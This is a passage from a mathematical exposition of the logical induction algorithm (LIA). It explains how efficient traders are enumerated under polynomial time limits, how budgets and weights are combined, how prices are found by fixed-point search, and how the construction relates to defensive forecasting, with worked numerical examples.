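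If a program could list all the efficient programs and nothing else, one could find out whether H ever finishes by running H while reading through the list. Either H finishes or X turns up on the list, so an answer always comes. But deciding whether an arbitrary program finishes is the halting problem, which no program can solve, so no program can produce this list. *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines* (Gajser, 2013) uses a construction like X to prove that no algorithm can check whether a given Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a program) runs in polynomial time.

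Even if we know that a program is efficient, we may not know how much time it needs. *Are runtime bounds in P decidable?*, a question on a forum for theoretical computer scientists, asks whether an algorithm can tell if a machine known to run in polynomial time takes at most a constant multiple of n^k steps, for a given k. Emanuele Viola posted a proof that no algorithm can.

### Pairing every program with a time limit

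Garrabrant and colleagues instead list pairs of a Turing machine M and a polynomial f with whole-number coefficients, such as 5n³ + 100. The trader for a pair runs M on the day number n for at most f(n) steps. If M stops in time and outputs a valid trading strategy for day n, the trader submits it. Otherwise, the trader submits the zero order.

A program can produce this list because it can list all machines and all polynomials separately. It can pair the first machine with the first polynomial, then the first machine with the second polynomial and the second machine with the first, and so on along the diagonals. In this order, machine m with polynomial p is at place (m + p − 1)(m + p − 2)/2 + m, so machine 3 with polynomial 2 is at place 9.

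Every trader on the list is efficient, because the time limit stops any program that runs too long, and counting steps adds little to the running time. Every efficient trader is also on the list. For example, if a trader's program never takes more than 5n³ + 100 steps on day n, the list entry that pairs the program with that polynomial gives exactly the trader's orders. The troublesome program X is on the list too, but if H finishes, the time limit cuts off X's endless loop and X submits zero orders from then on.

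*On the consistency of P=NP with fragments of ZFC* describes the same method, a variant of a trick by Baker, Gill and Solovay, as listing expressions for polynomial-time machines. The list includes at least one expression for every such machine and none for slower machines. The method avoids the impossibility proof because it doesn't require deciding whether a given program is efficient.

The list pairs each program with every polynomial time limit, so many pairs give a program too little time. A program that needs 5n³ + 100 steps on day n never finishes under a limit of n², so that pair never trades. Under a limit of n⁴, the program still fails on day 5, when it needs 725 steps and gets 625. It first finishes on day 6, when it needs 1,180 steps and gets 1,296, and it has enough time on every later day. This pair therefore gives the same trader with its first five days missing.

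The limit must grow with the day. If every program had a fixed limit of, say, 1,000 steps, the trader that buys "the digit of pi at position 10^n is a 7" would fail by day 1,000 at the latest, because writing 10^n takes n + 1 digits. A larger fixed limit would only delay the failure. Rice thinks the key to the proof is that the day number given to the program also sets how long it may run. The limit must also be a polynomial in n itself, not in the number of digits of n, because on day 1,000,000, for example, n has only seven digits but the order contains a number with 1,000,001 digits.

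Time limits work this easily only because a trader's program takes nothing but the day number as input. *Polynomial running times for polynomial-time oracle machines* (2017) considers programs that can also query an outside source, and proves that in general such a program cannot be given a clock, even if it runs in polynomial time. A trader's program never queries the market, since prices appear only as variables in the formulas it outputs.

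Each efficient trader appears on the list infinitely many times, because any larger polynomial works as well as the first one that fits. These repeats do no harm, since they only give the trader more weight in the sum, and the proof needs only one of its places on the list. No program could remove them all anyway. For any program H, there is a trader that buys a share on day n if H has finished within n steps. It is the same as the trader that never trades exactly when H runs forever, so a program that recognized every repeat would solve the halting problem.

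### The combined trader

Let B_n(k, b) be the order that the budget rule gives on day n for the trader at place k with budget b. The combined trader's order on day n is

F_n = the sum, over k = 1, 2, 3, … and b = 1, 2, 3, …, of 2^(-k-b) × B_n(k, b).

The trader at place 1 with budget 1 has weight 1/4, the trader at place 3 with budget 2 has weight 1/32, and all the weights add up to 1. Some other weights would also work.

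Before applying the budget rule, LIA sets the orders of the trader at place k to zero on every day before day k. The trader at place 5 therefore starts on day 5, and only the first n traders can trade on day n. Later traders also have smaller weights, but these only reduce the size of their orders. Without late starts, infinitely many traders could each order a different sentence on day 1, and the combined trader would have to write out an order for infinitely many sentences.

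A late start can change the budget a trader needs. Suppose the trader at place 3 buys 100 shares of a sentence on day 1 at 0.40, gains 60 when the proof appears on day 2, and stakes 50 of its winnings on day 3. If it starts on day 1, its worst plausible worth is −40, so a budget of 41 is enough. In the sum, it starts on day 3 without the 60, so it could lose 50 and needs a budget of 51.

### Why each day's order is finite

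On day n, each of the n active traders still contributes infinitely many terms to the sum, one for every budget. But budgets larger than anything the trader could have lost so far all have the same effect. So LIA computes a whole number C_n that, whatever the prices are, exceeds the total of all the shares each active trader buys or sells and all the cash it pays or receives through day n. A trader can't lose more than this total, so its worth stays above −C_n in every world. By the first property of the budget rule, any budget greater than C_n leaves its order unchanged.

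All the terms with b > C_n then contain the same order, so LIA can add their weights:

2^(-k) × (2^(-C_n-1) + 2^(-C_n-2) + …) = 2^(-k-C_n).

Each active trader k then contributes C_n orders with budgets 1 to C_n and one unbudgeted order with weight 2^(-k-C_n). The whole order for day n has n × (C_n + 1) terms and is a formula in the day's prices, like any other trading strategy.

C_n has to hold at every possible price, because LIA adds up the orders before the price setter chooses the day's prices. It can be computed because traders may build their formulas from only a few operations:

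- A price is at most 1, and a fixed number r is at most |r| in size.
- A sum is at most the sum of the bounds on its parts, and a product at most their product.
- A maximum is at most the larger of the two bounds.
- The reciprocal 1/max(1, x) is at most 1.

Working outwards from the prices and numbers in a trader's formula gives a bound on every quantity it could order. For example, a trader that buys a share at prices up to 0.70 and none from 0.80 upwards can use the formula max(0, min(1, 10 × (0.80 − p))). The rules give 0.80 + 1 = 1.80 for the inner bracket and 18 after multiplying by 10, and the minimum and maximum leave 18 unchanged. Since the cash for a trade is never more than the number of shares, Garrabrant and colleagues double the bound, to 36. The trader never buys more than one share, but an overestimate makes the sum longer without changing its value, because the extra terms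 all contain the same order.

### Three traders on day 3

Only the first three traders on the list matter on day 3. Suppose they are A, B and C from the earlier examples, in that order. On day n, A buys one share of the new sentence φ_n, B sells two and C sells n. The proof of φ_n arrives a day later.

Suppose the price of the new sentence was 0.40 on days 1 and 2, which the price setter's condition allows. Trader A has traded on both days and gained 1.20. B started on day 2 and has lost 1.20. C starts on day 3. Up to day 3, A may have traded three shares, B four and C three. Doubling these to account for cash gives totals of at most 6, 8 and 6. C_3 must be more than 8, so LIA can use 9, which makes 3 × 10 = 30 terms.

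Many of these terms are the same at any one price. At a price of 0.40, they come down to six rows:

| Trader | Budget | Weight | Money left | Loss on the full order if φ₃ is true | Shares ordered | Weighted shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 or more | 1/2 | at least 2.20 | none | +1 | +0.500 |
| B | 1 | 1/8 | barred | – | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1/16 | 0.80 | 1.20 | −1.333 | −0.083 |
| B | 3 or more | 1/16 | at least 1.80 | 1.20 | −2 | −0.125 |
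| C | 1 | 1/16 | 1.00 | 1.80 | −1.667 | −0.104 |
| C | 2 or more | 1/16 | at least 2.00 | 1.80 | −3 | −0.188 |

The weighted shares add up to zero, so the combined trader doesn't trade at 0.40. It gives the price setter a formula for this total at any price. At a price of 0, B and C cut back more because selling is riskier for them, and the combined trader buys 0.1125 shares. At a price of 1, they sell in full, and the combined trader sells 0.125 shares. It could gain at most 0.125 at any price, which equals the price setter's limit for day 3. Every price from 0 to 1 is therefore acceptable, even though φ₃ is about to be proved.

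If the price is 0.40 again, B and C sell much less on day 4. B has now lost 2.40 and C has lost 1.80, so the rule also bars B with budget 2 and C with budget 1, and it cuts back the next few copies. At 0.40, B and C together would sell 0.195 weighted shares of φ₄, while A would still buy 0.5. The combined trader would buy about 0.305 shares and gain 0.183 if φ₄ is true, which exceeds the day 4 limit of 0.0625. So if the trader at place 4 does nothing, the price must be at least 0.725.

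Each further loss removes more copies of B and C. All of A's copies keep trading, since A is never down by more than 0.40.

### Proof that the combined trader dominates its members

Garrabrant and colleagues show that if some efficient trader exploits the market, the combined trader exploits it too. Their proof holds for any sequence of prices, so it doesn't depend on how the price setter works.

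The trader is kth on the list. Starting it on day k removes at most k − 1 days of orders, and those orders contain a fixed total of shares and cash, c. In any plausible world, the late-starting trader is therefore worth at least the original trader's worth minus c. The original's worth is bounded below but not above, so the same is true of the late starter's worth, and the late starter also exploits the market. By the third property of the budget rule, its budgeted version then exploits the market for some b.

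On any day, and in any world plausible on that day, the combined trader's worth is 2^(-k-b) times this member's worth, plus the weighted worth of all the other budgeted traders. The budget rule guarantees that a trader with budget b′ is never worth less than −b′, so the weighted worth of the others is at least minus the sum of b′ × 2^(-k′-b′) over all places k′ and budgets b′.

To find that sum, start with one place and add up b′/2^(b′) over all budgets, which gives 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …. Taking 1/2^(b′) once from every term gives 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. From the second term on, there is another 1/2^(b′) to take, which gives 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1/2. From the third term on there is a third, which gives 1/4, and so on. The total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. Place k′ has a further weight of 2^(-k′), and these weights add up to 1, so the sum over all places is still 2. On every day and in every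 plausible world,

worth of the combined trader ≥ 2^(-k-b) × worth of the budgeted member − 2.

This is the earlier inequality for a sum of traders whose losses are limited, with w = 2^(-k-b) and L = 2, so the combined trader exploits the market. By the same calculation over all its members, its value never falls below −2.

The 2 is finite only because of the budgets. Without them, trader C's unlimited losses alone would make the sum infinite.

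In the example with three traders, A with a budget of 1 has weight 1/4. The price setter keeps the combined trader's worth at 1 or less, so A with this budget can never be worth more than 4 × (1 + 2) = 12.

The inequality allows the combined trader to exploit a market that no single trader exploits. If, for every k, the trader at place k gained 4^k without ever risking a loss and then stopped, each trader's gains would be bounded, so none would exploit the market. But the copy of trader k with a budget of 1 would add 2^(k-1) to the combined trader's worth, which would then grow without limit. By stopping the combined trader, LIA may therefore also rule out markets that no efficient trader exploits.

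## Setting prices the combined trader cannot profit from

The combined trader exploits any market that one of its members exploits, so LIA needs prices from which the combined trader cannot profit. On day n, the price setter chooses prices at which the combined trader's order for that day gains at most 2^(-n) in any world, plausible or not. The price setter therefore does not use the deductive process, which affects prices only through the budget rule and the traders' own programs.

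### Moving one price

Suppose first that the order trades only one sentence. If the strategy buys at the current price, the price may be too low, so raise it by the number of shares in the order. If the strategy sells, lower the price by the same rule, and never let it leave the range from 0 to 1. In symbols, the new price is

max(0, min(1, p + T(p))),

where T(p) is the number of shares the strategy orders at price p, negative for a sale. It is odd to add a number of shares to a price, but only the direction of the move matters for the proof.

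In the example with traders A, B and C, suppose the price was 0.40 on the first three days. On day 4 the combined trader buys 0.305 shares at 0.40, which moves the price to 0.705. It then buys 0.229 shares at 0.705, which moves the price to 0.934, and 0.156 shares at 0.934, which moves the price to its maximum of 1. At 1 the trader would still buy 0.125 shares, but the price can't rise any further. Each share is worth at most 1, so the trader gains nothing from this purchase in any world.

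A price that this adjustment leaves unchanged is a fixed point. Repeating the adjustment doesn't always reach one. Suppose a strategy buys 10 × (0.50 − p) shares at price p. At 0.40 it buys one share, and the price goes to 1. It then sells five shares, and the price drops to 0. There it buys five shares, and the price returns to 1, so the price alternates between 0 and 1 forever. There is still a fixed point at 0.50, where the strategy orders nothing.

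When the strategy trades only one sentence, a fixed point always exists. If the strategy doesn't buy at 0, then 0 is a fixed point, and if it doesn't sell at 1, then 1 is. If it buys at 0 and sells at 1, its order must be zero at some price in between, because the order changes continuously with the price, and that price is a fixed point.

### Moving many prices together

An order for one sentence can depend on the price of another, so the prices have to be set together. Let x be the price of φ and y the price of ψ, and suppose the strategy buys y − 0.50 shares of φ and 0.50 − x shares of ψ. If y is 1, the strategy buys φ at any price, so x has to be 1. It then sells ψ at any price, so y has to be 0. That makes it sell φ, so x has to be 0, which makes it buy ψ, so y has to be 1 again. Adjusting one price at a time this way repeats the cycle forever and never reaches x = y = 0.50, the only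 prices that work.

Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which states that any continuous map from a cube to itself has at least one fixed point, a point that it maps to itself. If the order involves m sentences, the possible price lists form an m-dimensional cube. The map adjusts all m prices at once by the rule above. It is continuous because the orders are continuous, so some price list is a fixed point.

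At a fixed point, the strategy buys a sentence only if its price is 1 and sells a sentence only if its price is 0. If it bought φ at a price below 1, the adjustment would raise the price, and if it sold φ at a price above 0, the adjustment would lower it. Now take any world W. The order's gain in W is the sum, over the sentences it trades, of

(number of shares of φ) × (W(φ) − price of φ),

where W(φ) is 1 if φ is true in W and 0 if not. If the strategy buys φ, the second factor is W(φ) − 1, which is at most 0. If it sells φ, the number of shares is negative and the second factor is W(φ) − 0, which is at least 0. No term in the sum is positive, so the order gains nothing in W.

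If a strategy buys one share when the price is below 0.50 and sells one share otherwise, the price adjustment has no fixed point. The strategy trades at every price, so the adjustment raises every price below 0.50 and lowers every other price.

### Settling for rational prices

The fixed point may not be rational, but the listed prices must be. For example, a strategy that buys 1 − 2p² shares at price p stops trading only when p is 1/√2, or about 0.7071. At a price of 0.70 it buys 0.02 shares and can gain 0.006, which is within day n's limit of 2^(-n) through day 7. At a price of 0.707, the possible gain stays within the limit through day 13.

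Some rational price list keeps the order's gain below 2^(-n) in every world. At given prices, the gain in a world depends only on the truth values of the m traded sentences, so the largest gain over all worlds is the maximum of 2^m continuous functions of the prices and is therefore continuous. It is at most 0 at the fixed point, so it stays below 2^(-n) at all price lists near enough to the fixed point, and some of those are rational.

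The price setter goes through the rational price lists one by one instead of looking for the fixed point. For each list, it works out the combined trader's order and checks the gain under every assignment of truth values to the traded sentences. It stops at the first list that passes. The fixed point matters only because its existence guarantees that the search will eventually end.

The list that passes may be far from any fixed point. On day 3 in the example, every price from 0 to 1 passes, so a search that tries 0 first gives φ₃ probability 0 a day before its proof appears. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that LIA's running time depends heavily on the order in which it lists traders and rational numbers. Its early prices also depend heavily on that order.

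### The whole algorithm and its proof

LIA starts with an empty record of prices. Each day, the combined trader uses the record to produce an order, the price setter searches for prices that limit the gain on that order, and LIA adds those prices to the record.

Suppose that some efficient trader exploits these prices. The trader is on the list, so by the dominance proof the combined trader exploits them too, and its worth over plausible worlds has no upper bound. But the price setter's daily limits add up to less than 1 over any number of days, so the combined trader's worth stays below 1 in every world. This contradiction means that no efficient trader exploits LIA's prices, so LIA computes a logical inductor. Any computable positive limits with a finite total would work in place of 2^(-n).

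### A limit on each trader's profit

The proof shows only that each efficient trader's gains are limited if its losses are. An explicit limit follows from the two lemmas behind the proof, although it is a deduction from them and not a theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues state. Let G be the worth of the trader at place k with budget b, on some day and in some world plausible on that day. Its contribution to the combined trader is 2^(-k-b) × G. The other members together lose at most 2, and the combined trader is worth less than 1, so

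2^(-k-b) × G − 2 < 1, and therefore G < 3 × 2^(k+b).

The limit holds on every day and in every plausible world.

| Place k | Budget b | Limit on the trader's worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 |
| 1 | 2 | 24 |
| 3 | 2 | 96 |
| 10 | 5 | 98,304 |
| 100 | 1 | about 7.6 × 10^30 |

Trader A, which buys one share of φ_n on each day n, is at place 1. It is never down by more than 1, so a budget of 2 never restricts it. On day n, one plausible world makes φ_n true, and in that world A's worth is the sum, over all days so far, of 1 minus that day's price. This sum must stay below 24. A gains more than 0.10 on each day when the price of that day's sentence is below 0.90, so there must be fewer than 240 such days.

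The same trader at place 100 would have a limit too large for the argument to be useful in estimating when the prices improve. A stricter price setter would hardly help, since limiting the combined trader's total gain to 0.001 instead of 1 would only reduce the factor of 3 to 2.001. The remaining 2 comes from what the other members may lose.

### Forecasting against a known bettor

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer had already used the same idea to make forecasts in *Defensive Forecasting* (2005). Their paper describes a game played over a series of yes-or-no events. In each round, a sceptic announces how many tickets she will buy at each possible price, as a continuous function S of the price p. The forecaster then names a price, which is also his probability for the event. After that, the event either happens or doesn't, and each ticket pays 1 if it does.

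The forecaster can prevent the sceptic from gaining in any round. If S is zero at some price, he names that price. If S is positive at every price, he names 1, and if S is negative at every price, he names 0. This is the price setter's rule for a single sentence, and it needs no assumption about the events, which may even depend on the forecast. According to *Predictions as statements and decisions*, Takemura first obtained a version of the result in 2004, as a betting-game counterpart to a lemma by Levin about tests of randomness.

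The result is useful because a statistical test can take the form of a betting strategy. For example, if events forecast at 0.30 happen half the time, a sceptic can make money by buying tickets whenever the price is near 0.30. If such a strategy never makes money against a forecaster, the forecasts pass the test.

The forecasts are only as good as the tests they are designed to pass. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025), a tutorial on these methods, begins with a test that compares only the average forecast with the average outcome. The method that passes it forecasts 0 first, then repeats the previous outcome each time. For a basketball player's free throws, it forecasts 1 after every hit and 0 after every miss. After T throws, the two averages differ by at most 1/T, which is nearly as good as any method can do, but the forecasts don't help estimate the player's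 chance of scoring.

Vovk and colleagues get better forecasts by giving the sceptic many bets at once, each active only when the price is near a particular value. On 1,000 random bits, a simplified version gave almost the same forecasts as Laplace's rule, which estimates the probability of a 1 from the proportion of 1s so far. When 1,000 zeros followed, the forecasts fell fairly quickly. They rose again during the next 1,000 bits, all ones, but stayed near 0.5 for a while on the way up. LIA takes the same approach much further, since its single bettor includes every efficient trader.

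A forecaster with one event per round can find the price by bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval that contains it. Perdomo and Recht add that an approximate zero of S is good enough if the error shrinks fast enough from round to round, and that the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the accuracy. LIA prices many sentences at once by trying one price list after another, without such a shortcut, which is one reason it is so slow.

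*Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, by Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues, proves a version for several events at once, using the Schauder–Tikhonov theorem, an extension of Brouwer's theorem to spaces with infinitely many dimensions. The forecast is now a point in the smallest closed convex set that contains every possible outcome. If the outcomes are all the ways of assigning 0 or 1 to m sentences, they are the corners of a cube and the set is the whole cube. There is then a price list at which the order gains nothing at any corner, which is what the price setter needs.

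The theorem also works if the outcomes are only the assignments plausible on the day. There are then prices in a smaller set at which the order gains nothing in any plausible world. LIA's proof would still work with these prices, because every world that is plausible later is also plausible today. Whenever the order trades both A and "not A", their prices would also add up to exactly 1 that day, which LIA's prices need not do.

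### Bettors whose orders jump

Orders must be continuous here for the same reason as in LIA. The statistician Philip Dawid constructed events that each happen exactly when the forecast for that event is below 0.5, like the sentences χ. On these events, every forecaster fails a test that sharply separates forecasts below 0.5 from the rest. Vovk and colleagues find that their forecasts tend to 0.5 here, as LIA's prices for χ do, and that no continuous test detects the failure.

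The forecaster can also handle orders that jump by choosing the forecast at random. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) derives this random method from the continuous one by smoothing the bettor's order over nearby prices. If there are n possible outcomes, the forecaster needs to choose among at most n forecasts.

A bettor might buy one ticket at prices below 0.50 and sell one at 0.50 or more. If the forecaster picks 0.49 or 0.51 with equal probability, the bettor gains 0.01 on average whether or not the event happens, and moving both prices closer to 0.50 shrinks this gain. Picking randomly limits the gain only if the event does not depend on which price is picked. The truth of χ does depend on the price, so a random choice would not help LIA with sentences like χ.

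### Markets built against one trader

LIA has to find one market that works against every efficient trader, which is much harder than building a market against a single trader. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) takes any program that always finishes and gives its position as an exact rational number, and constructs a sequence of prices for one asset on which every position the program takes loses money. The price falls by a fixed percentage if the program holds the asset and rises by that percentage if the program has sold it short. If the program holds nothing, the price still moves but the program earns nothing.

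Suppose the price starts at 100 and moves by 10% at each step, and a trading program holds one unit, then sells one short, and then does nothing. The prices are 100, 90, 99 and 108.9, so the program loses 10 and then 9. The program that generates the prices contains the trader's code, so it does not need to observe the trades. Svozil presents his proofs as an exposition of known ideas, not as a new impossibility result.

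No single sequence of prices can make every trader lose, since a trader who always holds the asset and one who is always short can't both lose on the same move. LIA only aims to prevent traders from making unlimited profits at limited risk. Svozil's market sets the next price after the trader has committed to a position, so it determines who wins. LIA can't control whether a sentence is true, so it has to set a price at which the combined trader's order gains almost nothing either way.

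The construction depends on exact positions. Svozil also considers traders whose programs give each position only to any desired accuracy, so computing a position may never show whether it is slightly positive or exactly zero. He describes one such trader that gains in at least one period on every computable price sequence with moves of this fixed size. For each such trader, there is still a computable sequence on which its total gain is never positive. LIA avoids the difficulty because its traders must use formulas that give exact rational numbers at rational prices, which the price setter can check.

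Svozil also proves the reverse. If a known program generates prices that always move, a trader who runs that program can profit on every move. LIA's prices come from a program, so a trader with enough time could run LIA, buy χ when its price is below 0.50 and sell it otherwise. If it waited for each sentence to settle before trading the next, it would exploit LIA. The proof that LIA is a logical inductor implies that no such trader is efficient.

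LIA runs its traders' programs, and one of those programs could run LIA. The time limits on the traders' programs prevent the two from running each other forever.

### Who takes the other side

LIA puts every efficient trader into one market and finds prices that none of them exploits. Conversely, the prices of any logical inductor are the prices of some market that contains every efficient trader. A market here means a collection of traders whose buy and sell orders balance at the day's prices.

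Under the budget rule, an efficient trader T can gain only some finite amount G at the inductor's prices. T doesn't exploit those prices, so either its gains are limited or its possible losses are unlimited, in which case the budget rule eventually bars it from trading. A second trader M that always places the opposite order loses what T gains. M can therefore never lose more than G, and a budget above G never restricts it. At the inductor's prices, the two orders cancel every day. If T did exploit the prices, M's losses would be unlimited and would exceed any budget.

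To include all efficient traders, M can oppose a weighted sum of them. The total budget of the traders in the sum must be finite, as it is in LIA, where the weighted losses come to at most 2. But a finite budget only limits the traders' losses, and M also needs a limit on their gains. For example, the earlier traders that gain 4^k and then stop each have finite gains, but the sum of those gains under LIA's weights is infinite.

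Smaller weights solve this. Give each trader a budget of 1, let G_k be the most that trader k can gain with that budget, and give it weight 2^(-k)/(1 + G_k). The weighted traders together then gain less than 1, and every efficient trader is still in the market. These weights may not be computable, so the argument proves that such a market exists but doesn't provide a way to run it. The orders also cancel at all nearby prices, because M mirrors the others there too, so this market is consistent with the inductor's prices but doesn't determine them.

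LIA has no trader like M. On day 4 in the example, the price setter can choose a price of 1, at which the combined trader buys 0.125 shares that nobody sells. For every efficient trader, the list contains another that places the opposite orders, but the two have different places in the list and different weights, so their orders don't generally cancel. M is easy to add afterwards, because the combined trader's worth always stays below 1. A trader that takes the other side of all its orders therefore always loses less than 1, so a budget of 1 is enough.

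## Choosing the weights and the budget sizes

The limit on a trader's profit, 3 × 2^(k+b), grows so quickly because Garrabrant and colleagues chose the weights 2^(-k-b). Powers of two make the sums easy, but the dominance proof works for a wide range of weights, some of which give much smaller limits.

### What the proof requires

Let w(k, b) be the weight of the copy of the kth trader with budget b. The weight must be the same every day. The proof uses a copy of each exploiter with a large enough budget, so every trader must have positive weights at arbitrarily large budgets. Using only the budgets 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would be enough.

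The weighted losses must also have a finite total,

L = the sum of b × w(k, b) over all places k and budgets b,

which is 2 for the paper's weights. It isn't enough for the weights themselves to have a finite total. Suppose the weights for the different budgets are 1/(b(b+1)), which add up to 1. The weighted loss at budget b is then 1/(b+1), and these add up to infinity.

Trader B, for example, loses 1.20 a day when the price is 0.40. After 1,000 days, its copies with budgets up to 1,200 have lost everything, and the rest have lost 1,200 each. Their total weighted loss is 7.7, leaving aside the weight for B's place in the list. After a million days it is 14.6, and it grows without limit. Trader A's gains grow faster than that, but another efficient trader can sell 10^(n²) shares on day n, since that number has only n² + 1 digits. Its weighted loss after n days is about 2.3n², which eventually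 exceeds A's total gains at 0.60 a day. The combined trader would then lose money without limit in a market that A exploits.

Finally, LIA has to be able to write out each day's order. Only finitely many traders can be active on any day, but the trader at place k need not start on day k. LIA could activate the first 2^n traders on day n, for example. It also has to replace all the copies with very large budgets by a single term, as it does for budgets above C_n. The weight of that term must be a rational number that LIA can compute exactly, because a trading strategy contains only rational numbers.

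With any weights that meet these conditions, the argument for the profit limit gives

worth of the trader < (1 + L) / w(k, b).

Multiplying every weight by 1,000 hardly changes this limit. It multiplies L by 1,000 too, and the limit comes down to just over L/w(k, b). The weights therefore needn't add up to 1. For a given budget b, the limit depends almost entirely on the copy's share of the total weighted loss, s = b × w(k, b)/L, because L/w(k, b) equals b/s. A copy that risks 5 and has a share of 1/1,000 can gain up to about 5,000. The shares add up to 1, so giving one copy a larger share means giving others a smaller one.

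### Place in the list or length of the program

Suppose LIA lists programs as bit strings in order of length. There are 2^ℓ − 1 strings shorter than ℓ bits, counting the empty one, so the programs with ℓ bits occupy places 2^ℓ to 2^(ℓ+1) − 1. A weight of 2^(-k) at place k gives each of these programs a weight of at most 2^(-2^ℓ). The first program with ten bits is at place 1,024 and has a weight of 2^(-1,024), or about 6 × 10^(-309).

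The weights get even smaller when LIA pairs programs with time limits. In the diagonal order described earlier, the pair of program 1,024 and the first polynomial is at place 524,800. Its weight is 2^(-524,800), which has almost 158,000 zeros after the decimal point.

A weight of 2^(-ℓ) would give the ten-bit program 1/1,024. But there are 2^ℓ strings of length ℓ, so the weights at each length would add up to 1 and the total over all lengths would be infinite. One fix is to divide each weight by ℓ(ℓ+1), since 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … = 1. The other is to use a prefix-free programming language, in which no program is the beginning of another. The weights 2^(-ℓ) then add up to at most 1, though programs tend to be somewhat longer.

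The table shows the ten-bit program's weight under each rule, without the time limits. It also shows the program's profit limit with a budget of 1, if the budgets keep their weights of 2^(-b).

| Rule | Weight | Limit on its worth |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(-k) at place k | about 6 × 10^(-309) | about 10^309 |
| 1/(k(k+1)) at place k | 1/1,049,600 | 6,297,600 |
| 2^(-ℓ)/(ℓ(ℓ+1)) at length ℓ | 1/112,640 | 675,840 |
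| 2^(-ℓ), prefix-free language | 1/1,024 | 6,144 |

The problem with 2^(-k) is that it falls far faster than it has to, not that it depends on place, since the second row uses places too. But weights can only fall so slowly. If they add up to 1 and never increase along the list, the first k weights are each at least as large as the kth, so the kth is at most 1/k. At place 2^ℓ this bound is 2^(-ℓ), the same as the weight by length.

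The dominance proof gives no reason to prefer short programs, since it works equally well when the first trader in the list has a program a million bits long. Giving shorter programs more weight, as Solomonoff's prior does for programs that predict sequences, relies on the assumption that the patterns worth learning have short descriptions. Someone who wants good probabilities for one kind of sentence might do better by starting the list with traders that specialize in it.

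### Budgets that double

The weights for budgets fall too quickly as well. A trader that needs a budget of 91 has to accept a factor of 2^(-91), although nothing in the proof calls for such a steep price. A gentler schedule follows from the conditions above, though it is not in the 2016 paper. Give each trader only the budgets 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, at weights 1/4, 1/16, 1/64, 1/256 and so on. The budget 2^j then has the weight 4^(-j), and its weighted loss is 2^j × 4^(-j) = 2^(-j). Over all budgets this comes to

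1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

If the weights for places add up to at most 1, the whole sum of traders never loses more than 1.

Every exploiter still has a copy that the budget rule never restricts, because some power of two is at least as large as the budget it needs. For an exploiter that needs a budget of 91, the smallest such power is 128 = 2^7, and the factor is 4^7 = 16,384.

| Budget needed | Factor with weights 2^(-b) | Budget used when doubling | Factor when doubling |
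|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 | 256 |
| 91 | about 2.5 × 10^27 | 128 | 16,384 |

The paper's weights are better only when a trader needs a budget of 1, 3 or 5, and only by a factor of two, because they allow a total weighted loss of 2 instead of 1. For any needed budget b above 1, the smallest sufficient power of two is less than 2b, so its weight reduces the trader's profit by a factor of less than 4b².

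This version also takes LIA less computation. In the earlier example on day 3, C_3 was 9, and each of the three traders contributed ten terms. With doubling budgets, each trader contributes one term for each of the budgets 2, 4 and 8, and one for all the larger budgets together, whose weights add up to 1/192, so the order has 12 terms instead of 30. If C_n is a million, each trader contributes 20 terms instead of a million and one.

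Since L is now at most 1, the limit on the worth of a trader at place k with budget 2^j is 2 × 2^k × 4^j. For trader A at place 1 with a budget of 2, this is 16, compared with 24 under the paper's weights. The limit falls much more for a trader that ties up a lot of money, such as the earlier one that buys a theorem a day at 0.90 and needs a budget of 91 when each proof takes 100 days. At place 1, that trader could make about 1.5 × 10^29 such purchases under the paper's weights before reaching the profit limit, but fewer than 655,360 with doubling budgets.

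If the weighted losses add up to 1, a budget of b can't have a weight above 1/b, so the factor for a trader that needs a budget of 91 is at least 91 under any schedule. Weights of 1/(2^j × j(j+1)) for the budget 2^j come closer to this limit, with a factor of 7,168 for the budget 128. But they break the rule about rational numbers, because the total weight of the budgets above any given one involves the natural logarithm of 2. LIA could avoid this by first choosing rational totals for the remaining budgets, then setting each weight to the difference between two neighbouring totals.

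### Simplicity without simplicity weights

All the theorems that Garrabrant and colleagues prove about logical inductors follow from the criterion, so they hold for LIA with any weights that meet the conditions. One of these theorems looks as if it should depend on the weights, because it says that simple sentences get a minimum probability. Let κ(φ) be the length of the shortest program, in a fixed prefix-free language, that outputs the sentence φ. Then there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every φ that the axioms do not refute,

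limit of the price of φ ≥ c × 2^(-κ(φ)).

Garrabrant and colleagues call this an Occam bound, after the principle of preferring simple explanations. Likewise, the limiting price of a sentence that the axioms do not prove is at most 1 − c × 2^(-κ(φ)). Both bounds matter only for undecided sentences, since the price of a theorem tends to 1.

The bound holds whatever order LIA lists its traders in, because the proof puts the simplicity weights inside the traders. It uses one trader for each whole number m. Trader m buys a sentence φ when its price is below 2^(-κ(φ))/(m+1), and it never buys more than m + 1 shares of any one sentence. It therefore spends at most 2^(-κ(φ)) on φ. With m = 3 and κ(φ) = 10, for example, it buys at most four shares, each for less than 1/4,096, and spends at most 1/1,024. These limits add up to at most 1 over all sentences, so the trader can buy any of infinitely many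 sentences and never lose more than 1. The combined trader limits its total loss across infinitely many traders in the same way.

No program can compute κ(φ), because finding the shortest program that outputs φ requires knowing that no shorter program ever will. The traders instead run more and more programs for longer and longer, and set the threshold using an estimate based on the programs that have output φ so far. The estimate of 2^(-κ(φ)) rises to the true value without exceeding it, so a trader may buy late but never overspends.

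Suppose that no constant c works. Then, for every m, there is an irrefutable sentence whose limiting price is less than half of trader m's threshold. At such low prices, trader m buys its full m + 1 shares. Some plausible world makes the sentence true, and in that world trader m is worth at least m, since it spent at most 1 in total.

None of these traders has to exploit the market on its own, since each may stop at a finite gain. Garrabrant and colleagues get the contradiction from a lemma about sequences of traders, and a simple construction shows why there should be one. Suppose one trader runs traders 4, 16, 64 and so on at weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It never loses more than 1. Trader 4^i is worth at least 4^i at some point, so at weight 2^(-i) it contributes 2^i. The total has no upper limit, so this efficient trader exploits the market, which is impossible in a logical inductor.

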